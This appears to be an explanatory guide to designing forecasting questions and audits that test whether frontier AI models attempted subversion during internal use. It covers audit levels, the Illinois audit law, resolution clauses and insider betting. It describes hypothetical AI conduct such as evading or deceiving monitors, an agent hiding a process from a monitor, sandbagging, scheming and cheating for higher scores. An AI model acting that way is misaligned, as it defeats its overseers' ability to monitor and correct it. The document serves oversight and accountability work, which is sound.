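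| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs across all computers, facilities inspected at short notice | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, which could mean, for example, any company that in the past year produced a system within three months of the state of the art. Nobody could carry out an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit when they wrote. They thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if companies and funders began investing heavily soon. AAL-4 is meant for uses such as checking that the United States and China are both keeping an AI safety agreement.

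For the subversion question, an AAL-1 auditor would mostly repeat what the company said. An AAL-2 auditor might find an attempt among the past incidents, which would be enough to resolve the question YES. But the logs on the AAL-2 list come from training and testing, so finding no attempt would be weak evidence that none occurred unless the auditor's terms also included logs of internal use.

Even AAL-3 auditors assume that the company's monitoring works as intended, but a model that attempts subversion may be trying to stop that monitoring from working. The levels rank audits mainly by how well they would expose a company that deceives its auditors, which is a somewhat different problem from a model that deceives the company. An AAL-3 auditor could partly check that the monitoring works by testing it with planted subversion attempts.

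### Which levels current arrangements reach

In January 2026, before Anthropic and OpenAI let in embedded evaluators, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. The pre-release tests by METR and AISI fit AAL-1, though some were shorter than the few weeks expected at that level. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports also fit AAL-1. METR read unredacted documents, as an AAL-2 auditor would, but it took many facts from Anthropic's answers, and AAL-2 auditors must rely mainly on evidence they gather directly.

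METR's embedded team at Anthropic comes closest to AAL-2, and its open-ended stay resembles AAL-3. But it can't see the models' architecture, whereas an AAL-3 auditor has full access to every model and can examine any system. Apollo's four months at OpenAI also meet several AAL-2 conditions, including access to some training data and interviews with staff. But OpenAI selects the material and approves the staff, so Apollo's findings deserve AAL-2 confidence only where Apollo saw the records itself. The six-day investigation of the Hugging Face attack doesn't fit the scale well, because it had excellent evidence but covered only one incident.

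None of these arrangements reaches AAL-3. They also lack a safeguard used in financial auditing, where an auditor who can't get enough evidence has to say so in the signed opinion. Brundage and colleagues want to adapt it for AI by having auditors draw an adverse conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason. Under that rule, a company couldn't leave an assessment silently, as the participants in METR's Frontier Risk Report could.

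### What Illinois will require

In July 2026, Illinois enacted the first American law requiring independent audits of AI developers. Neither California's nor New York's frontier AI law requires them (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois law, SB 315, applies to developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). They must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

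The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. The developer may set security rules, and the Illinois Senate's version of the bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, lets the developer restrict note-taking and require auditors to read documents on its premises.

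The Senate's version also specifies what the public would see. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. It must explain its redactions as far as it can without giving away what they protect. The report has to include:

- whether the developer "substantially complied" with the section of the act that the audit covers, and any material deviations
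- a detailed assessment of its internal controls
- the audit's method and the kind of information the auditor reviewed
- the staff involved and any conflicts of interest
- the lead auditor's signature, a requirement that Brundage and colleagues say has improved financial audits

A forecasting site could easily resolve a question such as "Will the first Illinois audit of OpenAI find that it substantially complied?" The question should stay open well into 2029, because the Senate's text sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. It should also cover the case where Illinois accepts compliance with an equivalent federal law instead.

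The audit would not settle the subversion question. The auditor checks whether the developer wrote and followed a safety framework and published what it had to. As in California, the framework must cover models that get around their overseers, so the auditor might look at how the developer searches for such attempts. But, as with an EU finding, a developer could comply even though a model had attempted subversion, or fail to comply just because it published a document late.

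An audit might still expose a false denial. The section the auditor checks also repeats California's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor who saw evidence against the company's public claims would have grounds to report it. The duty to report critical safety incidents, which are defined much as in California, is outside that section. However, Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit as covering the act's obligations generally. Question writers should check the signed act, since its wording on this point may differ from the Senate's.

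The White House Accord of September 2026 leaves more to the companies. It is voluntary, so a company that breaks its pledge to work with outside assessors risks embarrassment rather than a fine. Each company's terms with its assessors determine what the public learns. A question about whether a company has kept its pledge is easier to resolve if it asks whether a named assessor has published a report.

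### Auditing a company against its own promises

In Illinois, auditors will check a company against the company's own safety framework, so the company will write much of the standard for its audit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

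Many of the commitments were too vague to audit. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major steps, including pausing development, which makes it hard for an auditor to find that a company broke its commitment. All 12 companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. For the risk of losing control of a model, the risk closest to subversion, companies typically described research still to be done instead of safeguards.

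Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written frameworks, and a company may do more or less than it promised. Some frameworks, including Anthropic's, have also changed since then. But if the frameworks are still this vague in 2028, most companies will probably pass, and forecasts on the compliance question will be near 100% but give readers little information about safety. The auditor's assessment of internal controls may be more informative than the verdict.

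### When the company pays its auditor

Illinois allows the developer to pay its auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can still hope to be rehired the following year.

Brundage and colleagues want to stop companies from shopping for lenient auditors, and at AAL-3 they would require someone other than the company to pay for the audit. Options include insurers, a pool run by a regulator and a levy on the industry. They don't choose one, because there is little evidence about which works best. They also note that other professions treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. An AI auditor could struggle to keep each client below that share, because there are few frontier developers to audit.

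Some of the best evidence on how payment affects audits comes from pollution control in India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors for inaccurate reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

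The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into 233 that moved to a new system and 240 that stayed on the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
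- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Engineers also made surprise checks at some plants on the old system. Auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit for particles in the air, but 59% of the engineers' readings were above it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

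The new system cut false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from attracting better firms. Plants on the new system also polluted less. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which the regulator punished most severely.

These results allow a rough estimate of how often a clean report was correct. Under the old system, the engineers found about 56% of readings within the limit, while auditors reported about 85%. Assuming that auditors never reported a clean reading as a violation, a reading they passed had about a 66% chance of being within the limit (0.56 / 0.85), only ten percentage points higher than the rate for all readings. The same calculation gives about 92% for the new system.

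### Would the Gujarat reforms work for AI?

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts as a package, so they can't separate the effect of each part, though auditors' reported readings jumped when pay for accuracy began. They caution that the findings may not apply to other sectors, and that engineers might begin to collude with auditors over a longer period.

The biggest difference is that Gujarat had a numerical limit for each pollutant and a standard way to measure it. There is no agreed unit of subversion, so if a second auditor disagreed with the first, it might be unclear which was wrong. Paying auditors for accuracy would then mean paying them to agree with the second auditor, who might be mistaken.

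AI also has far fewer auditors. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms worked on the plants, and more wanted to join the new system than it could use. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialist organisations and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on the safety of frontier AI, at most about 70 of them at METR and Apollo. Choosing randomly among three or four organisations would achieve little, especially if only one of them were good at testing for deception. Developers would have a stronger reason than a textile plant to reject an auditor they hadn't chosen, because an auditor who also worked for a rival might leak their methods.

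The central pool matters less for an organisation like METR, which takes no payment from developers but depends on them for access. For such auditors, the experiment's most useful feature is that a plant couldn't replace an auditor who gave it a bad report. A law could do the same for AI without a lottery by giving the auditor a fixed term and access the developer couldn't withdraw. The Senate's version of the Illinois bill requires access for the audit but doesn't stop a developer from choosing a different auditor the next year.

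Repeat checks might work better for AI than for pollution, because emissions can change between visits but a stored log stays the same. A second organisation could reread a random 20% of the logs that the first had cleared, using the same definition of subversion, and publish how often it disagreed with the first. Forecasters could use that figure to estimate how many attempts the first auditor had missed. The estimate would probably be too low if both auditors relied on the same AI monitor.

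### Internal audit

Companies can also audit themselves. An internal audit department checks whether the company's controls work and reports directly to the board, so the managers it examines don't control what the board hears. Such departments are standard at listed companies and financial firms. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI developer might run one. The EU Code of Practice makes this more pressing, because companies that sign it must report to their board, or an equivalent body, on how well they manage the most serious risks, though they can decide who does the checking.

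Audits can examine the models, the technical systems around them, or the company's decision-making. Audits of models go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around safeguards. For the subversion question, audits of the surrounding systems matter most, because they test whether the logs capture the right activity and the monitoring works in live operation.

A company that uses its own staff for audits exposes fewer secrets, but an outside firm is more independent. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in combining the two, with an internal chief auditor who brings in outside specialists and decides how much each may see. Few companies had promised anything like this by December 2025, when seven of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined scored zero on internal audit.

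An internal audit department would make a poor resolver because its reports go to the board, and Brundage and colleagues think it has too little independence to provide credible assurance on its own. It could still make an outside audit much more useful. An outside auditor who arrives in November can't recover logs that a system failed to keep in March, but internal auditors who compared the logs with computing records every month could have noticed and recorded the gap.

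## Writing the question and resolving it

Even after an auditor or embedded evaluator examines the records, a forecasting site may be unable to resolve a question if nobody wrote down what would count as an answer. The claim that OpenAI's models "have not attempted subversion during internal use" needs seven clauses before forecasters can safely put a probability on it.

### The model question

**Will an outside assessor find that no OpenAI model attempted subversion during internal use in January and February 2027?**

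1. *Event.* Subversion is an act by a model, which no person asked for, that disables, evades, deceives or alters a system OpenAI uses to monitor, restrict or train its models. Failed attempts count. Three things do not: cheating on a task merely to raise its score, anything a model does in a test designed to provoke subversion, and stopping a monitor by accident during ordinary work.
2. *Models and dates.* The question covers every model OpenAI has trained, released or not, while it works for OpenAI's staff or automated systems between 1 January and 28 February 2027 (UTC). A model's own training is not internal use.
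3. *Resolver.* Apollo Research's finding decides the question. If Apollo publishes none, METR's finding counts, and failing that the UK AI Security Institute's. An official OpenAI statement that an attempt took place resolves the question NO. An OpenAI statement that none took place has no effect.
4. *Access.* A finding of no attempt counts only if the assessor states that it searched, with its own tools, records covering at least 90% of the computing time OpenAI spent on internal use in the period, and that those tools caught at least 90% of attempts planted as a test. A finding that an attempt took place needs no minimum.
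5. *Redactions and attestations.* A redacted report counts if readers can see the verdict and the assessor states that the missing text would not change it. OpenAI's attestations cannot stand in for the search in clause 4.
6. *Deadlines.* Forecasting closes on 31 December 2026. The finding must be public by 30 September 2027. If the assessor corrects it by 31 December 2027, the answer changes too.
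7. *Silence.* If no listed assessor publishes a finding that meets these terms by the deadline, the question resolves NO. If an assessor explains that it could not reach a finding for a reason other than OpenAI withholding records, the site annuls the question.

YES here means that the developer's claim held up. In the first section's question, "Will any OpenAI model attempt subversion?", YES meant the opposite, and the difference matters greatly when no report appears.

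Clause 1 excludes cheating for a higher score because it is too common, as the Hugging Face investigation showed. If it counted, the question would almost certainly resolve NO and nobody would learn much from the forecasts. A writer who cares about cheating should ask in a separate question how often it happens.

The period starts after the question opens to avoid asking about something that has already happened. Metaculus gives the example of a question on whether Facebook would add a certain feature, which had to resolve as Ambiguous because the feature already existed and the writer hadn't known. The period ends in February because Apollo's four months at OpenAI should end in mid-March.

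Clause 4 is the hardest to satisfy. Assuming the planted attempts resemble real ones, an assessor whose tools catch 90% of attempts would miss a single attempt one time in ten, and all of three independent attempts one time in a thousand. But OpenAI hasn't promised Apollo any unflagged logs, METR's agreement with the company covers a training run, and the UK institute has tested developers' monitors, not their logs. On the terms known in early December 2026, possibly none of the three could resolve the question YES.

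A question that can't realistically resolve YES is as useless as one that can't resolve NO. The writer should therefore send the draft to Apollo before posting it and ask whether its access would meet clause 4. If it wouldn't, the writer should narrow the title to "Will Apollo report finding no attempt in the records it examined?" and relax the resolution criteria to match. The narrower question is less valuable, but readers can see what it covers. Keeping the broader title while quietly dropping the access clause would be worse than posting either the original question or the narrower one.

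Showing the draft to a few forecasters also helps. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasting, uses the example "Will Waymo expand to London?" in its guide *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*. "Expand" could mean issuing a press release, getting a testing permit or carrying a paying passenger, and those may happen months apart. The guide recommends reading the forecasters' reasoning. If it is mostly about what the question means, the criteria need more work.

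### What silence should mean

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the claim has a 70% chance of being true. If it is true, a report has a 90% chance of appearing by the deadline. If it is false, the chance is only 30%, because the company withholds records, fights over redactions or ends the arrangement. Suppose also that any report that appears is correct.

| | Report appears | No report | Total |
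|---|---|---|---|
| Claim is true | 0.70 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 0.70 × 0.1 = 0.07 | 0.70 |
| Claim is false | 0.30 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 0.30 × 0.7 = 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Total | 0.72 | 0.28 | 1.00 |

If a question is annulled when no report appears, 28% of such questions are annulled, including 70% of those in which the developer's claim was false (0.21 / 0.30) and only 10% of those in which it was true. Of the questions that remain, 87.5% resolve YES (0.63 / 0.72). Someone who looked up the results of many such questions would conclude that developers' claims hold 87.5% of the time, when the true figure is 70%. The best forecast is also 87.5%, since forecasters are scored only when a report appears.

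If a question resolves NO when nobody publishes in time, every question gets an answer, but 7% of all questions resolve NO even though the claim was true. Those are about a fifth of the NOs (0.07 / 0.37). The best forecast is 63%, seven points below the true probability instead of 17.5 points above it.

The direction of the question matters as much as the rule. If it had asked whether a model *would* attempt subversion, a silent NO would mean that no model had attempted it, and that would be wrong in 21% of cases. *Will a Western frontier AI lab confirm an instance of unprompted strategic sandbagging by 2027?*, written in early 2026, has this form. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. The question resolves YES if one of five AI companies or four named outside testers confirms an unprompted case by the end of 2027, and NO otherwise. It is usable as a question about confirmations,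 but a NO would not show that no model had sandbagged.

Counting silence as NO works best when a missing report is probably bad news, as when an assessor has the staff and a firm publication date but the company can delay the report. Annulling would then let the company remove questions that were about to resolve against it. Counting silence as NO works badly when reports often go missing for innocent reasons. If a report appeared only half the time when the claim was true, silence would produce a wrong NO in 35% of all questions. With the other numbers unchanged, a silent NO is more likely to be wrong than right once the chance of a report on a true claim falls below 70%. Annulment is then the better rule, although it still inflates the share of YES answers.

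Embedded assessments are new, so innocent delays are likely. Clause 7 therefore annuls the question if the assessor explains that it ran out of time, as Apollo did with Claude Opus 4.6, but not if OpenAI withheld the records. Brundage and colleagues would treat withheld records similarly in audits.

A writer can also post a companion question on whether any listed assessor will publish a finding by the deadline. With the numbers above, forecasters should put that question at 72% and the main question at 63%. Dividing the second by the first gives 87.5%, the chance that the claim holds if a report appears. Readers can then see how much of the doubt is about the models and how much is about publication.

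### How questions fail

In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues at FutureSearch measured how often questions turn out to be unanswerable. In the autumn of 2025 their AI agents wrote 14,073 questions, mostly on politics, regulation and markets, and other agents discarded all but 1,499. In January 2026 AI agents resolved the remaining questions, and an expert forecaster resolved a random 100 of them by hand.

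The expert decided that three of the 100 should be annulled. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate an annulment rate of about 3.9% for the whole set, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 8.4%, and compare it with about 8% for Metaculus over its history. The comparison somewhat favors the generated questions, because they all resolved within about three months and the team had discarded every draft that an AI checker rated less than "great" for clarity, while Metaculus runs many questions for years. The interval also includes the Metaculus figure, and outside forecasters who read 149 of the generated questions rejected 8.1% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. These results suggest that between one in 50 and one in ten well-prepared questions fail, on subjects with far better public records than AI alignment.

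The reasons for the three annulments are more useful to a question writer than the rate. In all three cases, the report never appeared. A US government shutdown stopped one set of data, which no question writer could have controlled. The other two questions were faulty because they named sources that did not publish the figure they needed. A subversion question depends on one report from one assessor with a four-month contract, so it is much more vulnerable to a missing report than a question about inflation.

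Bosse and colleagues also found that questions are hard to resolve when NO requires proof that something did not happen. A lack of news is good evidence that a very public event, such as an American attack on Greenland, did not happen, but it is not good evidence for an obscure one. One question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list, and the AI resolvers got it wrong because they searched the web, found nothing and took that as an answer. A hidden attempt at subversion is much more obscure than a change to a public sanctions list, so finding nothing would be even weaker evidence that no attempt occurred.

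Other questions *resolve on a technicality*, when the outcome fits the wording but doesn't settle what the question was meant to find out. The set that contains the sandbagging question also includes one on whether an AI company will publish a method that detects scheming from a model's internal activity, with a score of at least 0.95 on scenarios the detector has not seen (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Neither answer would reveal much about whether the method works. The company chooses the scenarios, so it could reach 0.95 with easy ones. The scheming must also have emerged from training and not from instructions, and researchers have very few confirmed examples of that to test on, so the question could also resolve NO for lack of data.

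Clause 1 has exceptions for the same reason. Without them, the question would resolve if an agent restarted a crashed server and took the monitor down for a minute. No list of exceptions is complete, though, so the writer should also name someone to rule on cases the wording doesn't cover.

*Definitions change* while a question is open. The sandbagging question, written in February 2026, lists the "US AI Safety Institute" among its testers, a name that body had dropped the year before. A change of name is easy to handle, because Metaculus administrators try to replace a defunct or inadequate source with an equivalent unless the question forbids it. Changes of substance are harder. FutureSearch's guide includes the question "Will Anthropic make a formal public ASL-4-equivalent determination by May 2027?", where ASL-4 is a tier of safeguards in Anthropic's policy. The word "equivalent" keeps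 the question usable if the tier is renamed, but somebody then has to decide what is equivalent, and Anthropic rewrote that policy in February 2026.

The safest practice is to copy the full definition and its date into the criteria instead of linking to a page that the company can edit. If Apollo or OpenAI later changes its definition of subversion, the old one still applies to the question. If the assessor's report uses only the new definition, the resolver checks whether the published incidents would also meet the old one.

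Metaculus administrators can clarify an open question, usually soon after it opens or when the change adds detail without altering the meaning. They expect stronger evidence from anyone who first complains about the wording after the question closes. Forecasters who notice a gap in the wording should therefore raise it in the comments early, even if they had hoped to benefit from it.

### When nobody can see the evidence

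A question writer may find that no assessor can meet any reasonable access clause. The writer can still get an answer in other ways, but it will be to a slightly different question.

Resolution councils, such as those Metaculus appoints for its most important questions, are good at deciding whether the facts fit a question's wording. If Apollo described an agent that renamed a process so that the monitor skipped it, three sensible people could decide whether that was evasion. If each were right 80% of the time and they erred independently, a majority would be right about 90% of the time.

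A council without access is much weaker at judging whether the event happened at all. Its members would read the same redacted report and make the same mistake, so three votes would be little more reliable than one. The majority figure applies only if members make mistakes independently. A council is therefore best used alongside an assessor, to settle disputes about the wording. It would help a great deal if the developer let one member read the unredacted report, but that member would in effect become an assessor, and the site should publish the terms of access. Metaculus may replace a member who is unavailable, and the replacement might not have the same access, so the criteria should name an alternate whom the developer has also accepted.

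**Private confirmation.** The sandbagging question can resolve YES on unambiguous "credible private confirmation" from a named company or tester. This helps when an assessor is allowed to announce its verdict but not show its evidence. If the confidentiality agreement also covers the verdict, the assessor can't confirm it without breaking the agreement.

The clause needs a procedure, which the sandbagging question doesn't provide. Someone authorised to speak for the organisation should confirm in writing, and the site should publish who sent the confirmation, the date, and the exact sentence they confirmed. Forecasters still can't check the evidence, but they can hold the organisation to what it said. The developer's confirmation should count only when it goes against the developer's interest, because a careful forecaster updates much more on an admission than on a reassurance.

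Site administrators should not ask individual employees to confirm anything. OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had allegedly passed confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). OpenAI said that they had violated its protocols for sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). They are probably the same three who later criticised OpenAI's programme for embedded evaluators. Whatever the merits of that case, a forecasting site should not ask people to risk their jobs so that it can close a question on time.

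**A market that resolves on a later forecast.** Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that never needs the true answer. Forecasters arrive one at a time, and each sees every earlier forecast. After each forecast there is a fixed chance that the market ends. The final forecast then takes the place of the truth, and everyone except the last few forecasters is paid according to how far they moved the estimate towards it. The last few get a flat fee. If the previous estimate was *q*₀, a forecaster changed it to *q*, and the final forecast is *r*, the forecaster's score is

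*r* × ln(*q* / *q*₀) + (1 − *r*) × ln((1 − *q*) / (1 − *q*₀))

Someone who lowers the estimate from 70% to 50% scores about +0.17 if the final forecast is 40% and about −0.17 if it is 80%.

Forecasters may try to mislead whoever comes last, or guess what that person is likely to think. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is the best strategy, given that the others are honest, when enough people with independent information forecast later, because their information outweighs any attempt to mislead. They assume that all the forecasters are rational, share the same starting beliefs, and hold private clues that are independent of one another once the truth is fixed.

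Under their formula, if each later forecaster has a private clue that points the right way 70% of the time, about 45 forecasters are enough to guarantee that the final forecast a person should expect is within one percentage point of that person's own honest belief. If the clues are right only 55% of the time, it takes about 460 forecasters, and if they are no better than a coin toss, no number is enough.

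For the subversion question, outsiders' clues are almost uninformative and hardly independent, since everyone has read the same system cards and news stories. The market would settle on a well-informed guess from the public record, which is roughly what an ordinary forecasting site already shows before a question closes. Honesty is one stable outcome, but so is nobody revealing anything, because everybody then scores zero and nobody can do better alone. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that experiments with related schemes have had mixed results.

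The design would suit a question on which many people each hold a different piece of the evidence. OpenAI's engineers are such a group, since each sees a few systems. A market among staff could help the company, or an embedded evaluator, decide where to look. It would do little to help the public learn whether a model attempted subversion.

### People who already know the answer

A question about a company's private records invites forecasts from people who have read them. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI fired an employee after finding that they had used its confidential information "in connection with external prediction markets". Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* adds that the data firm Unusual Whales had flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts on the prediction market Polymarket as suspected insider bets on OpenAI events since March 2023. Many concerned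 release dates, such as GPT-5's. The firm looked at features like account age and bet size, so some of the 77 may have been lucky bets by outsiders. Both articles relay a WIRED report.

In May 2026 American prosecutors charged a Google software engineer, Michele Spagnuolo, with fraud and money laundering. They allege that he used internal data to bet on who would be the most-searched person of 2025 and made about $1.2 million on Polymarket (CBS News, *Google employee accused of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading*). Google said he had used a tool open to all its employees. In September his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges (Slashdot, *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling*, 2026).

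One argument for letting insiders bet is that their bets move the price towards the truth. KIOS's *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (2026) describes Discord users pointing to Spagnuolo's account and suggesting that others check it before betting. On a question about subversion, a price moved by insiders might be the only public sign that something had gone wrong. But KIOS also notes that trading on confidential information is illegal under federal law, even though the rules for these markets are looser than those for shares. Outsiders who expect to lose to insiders will stop forecasting, and a few confident accounts are poor evidence if nobody can tell whether they belong to insiders.

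Some insiders can also change the answer to this kind of question. If a market priced the model question at 63 cents for YES and 37 cents for NO, with each paying a dollar if right, a $10,000 bet on NO would return about $27,000 if it won. An employee who knew of an attempt in January could make that bet. An employee with a say over redactions could make it even knowing that the models had behaved perfectly, and then hold up the report until 1 October. Treating silence as NO makes that delay profitable. Annulling the question and returning the stakes would remove that incentive, but would give anyone about to lose a reason to delay.

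Kalshi, a rival to Polymarket, has fined a user who traded on inside information from a job with the YouTube star MrBeast, and in March 2026 it announced that it would block politicians, athletes and others from certain politics and sports markets, as Fortune (2026) reports. A question writer on any site can take similar steps:

- Bar the developer's staff, the assessor's staff, the resolver and any council members from forecasting, and say so in the criteria.
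- Close forecasting before the period begins, as clause 6 does, so that nobody can have seen the records in question. Insiders will still know what happened in the autumn, which is an advantage but a smaller one.
- If forecasting has to stay open longer, close it before the assessor sends anyone a draft.
- Prefer points to money. Metaculus's ordinary questions pay nothing, though some of its tournaments have cash prizes.

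Anonymous accounts make the first rule hard to enforce. It still matters, because someone who breaks it can't claim afterwards that the site allowed it.

### When two resolvers disagree

The order in clause 3 applies when an assessor publishes nothing, but not when two assessors publish reports that contradict each other. Suppose Apollo reports that it found no attempt, and a month later METR reports that an agent hid a process from a monitor in February. The criteria should include steps for this case, in a fixed order, so that the administrator doesn't choose between the two organisations after learning what each reported.

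1. Wait until both reports are public or the deadline has passed. Early press accounts often leave out the definitions.
2. Check that both findings are about the same event, models and dates. Many disagreements end here, as with the UK institute's hacking tests, where one account counted actions and another counted runs.
3. Set aside a finding of no attempt if it doesn't meet the access clause.
4. If one assessor describes a specific attempt and the other found none, ask the second whether it examined the records of that event. If it didn't, the finding of an attempt stands and the question resolves NO. Failing to find something in records one never saw is no evidence against it.
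5. If both saw the event and disagree about what it was, apply the written definition to the published description. The resolution council, if there is one, does this.
6. If the wording fits both readings equally well, follow the assessor named first in the criteria. Annul the question only if the criteria name no order.
7. Publish the reasoning, and allow two weeks for objections before the scores become final.

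In the example, if Apollo's list of records had not included the February log, step 4 would settle the matter against Apollo without implying that it had done poor work. If Apollo had seen the log and judged that the agent hid the process by accident, the administrator would go on to step 5 and the exception for accidents in clause 1.

Metaculus sometimes re-resolves a question when it learns that the first answer was wrong on the information available at the time, and criteria can provide for re-resolution in advance. That is worth doing here because evidence from inside a company tends to come out late, through a lawsuit or a former employee. But re-resolution needs a final date. The model question keeps its answer after 31 December 2027 even if that answer turns out to be false, in which case the site should note the error on the page.

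### Checking a resolution

Someone who comes across a resolved question of this kind, perhaps quoted in an article as proof that a company's models are safe, can check it in a few minutes:

- Does YES mean that the company's claim held, or that somebody found a problem?
- Who declared the answer, and did the criteria name them before forecasting opened?
- Did the assessor search the records itself, or rely on the company's attestations?
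- What share of the company's internal use did the search cover, and how many planted attempts did it catch?
- Did the answer come from a finding, or from a rule about silence?
- If a report never appeared, did anybody explain why?
- Did the definition of subversion change between the opening of the question and the report?
- Could anyone who knew the answer, or could delay it, have forecast on the question?
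- Has any evidence come out since the final date for changing the answer?
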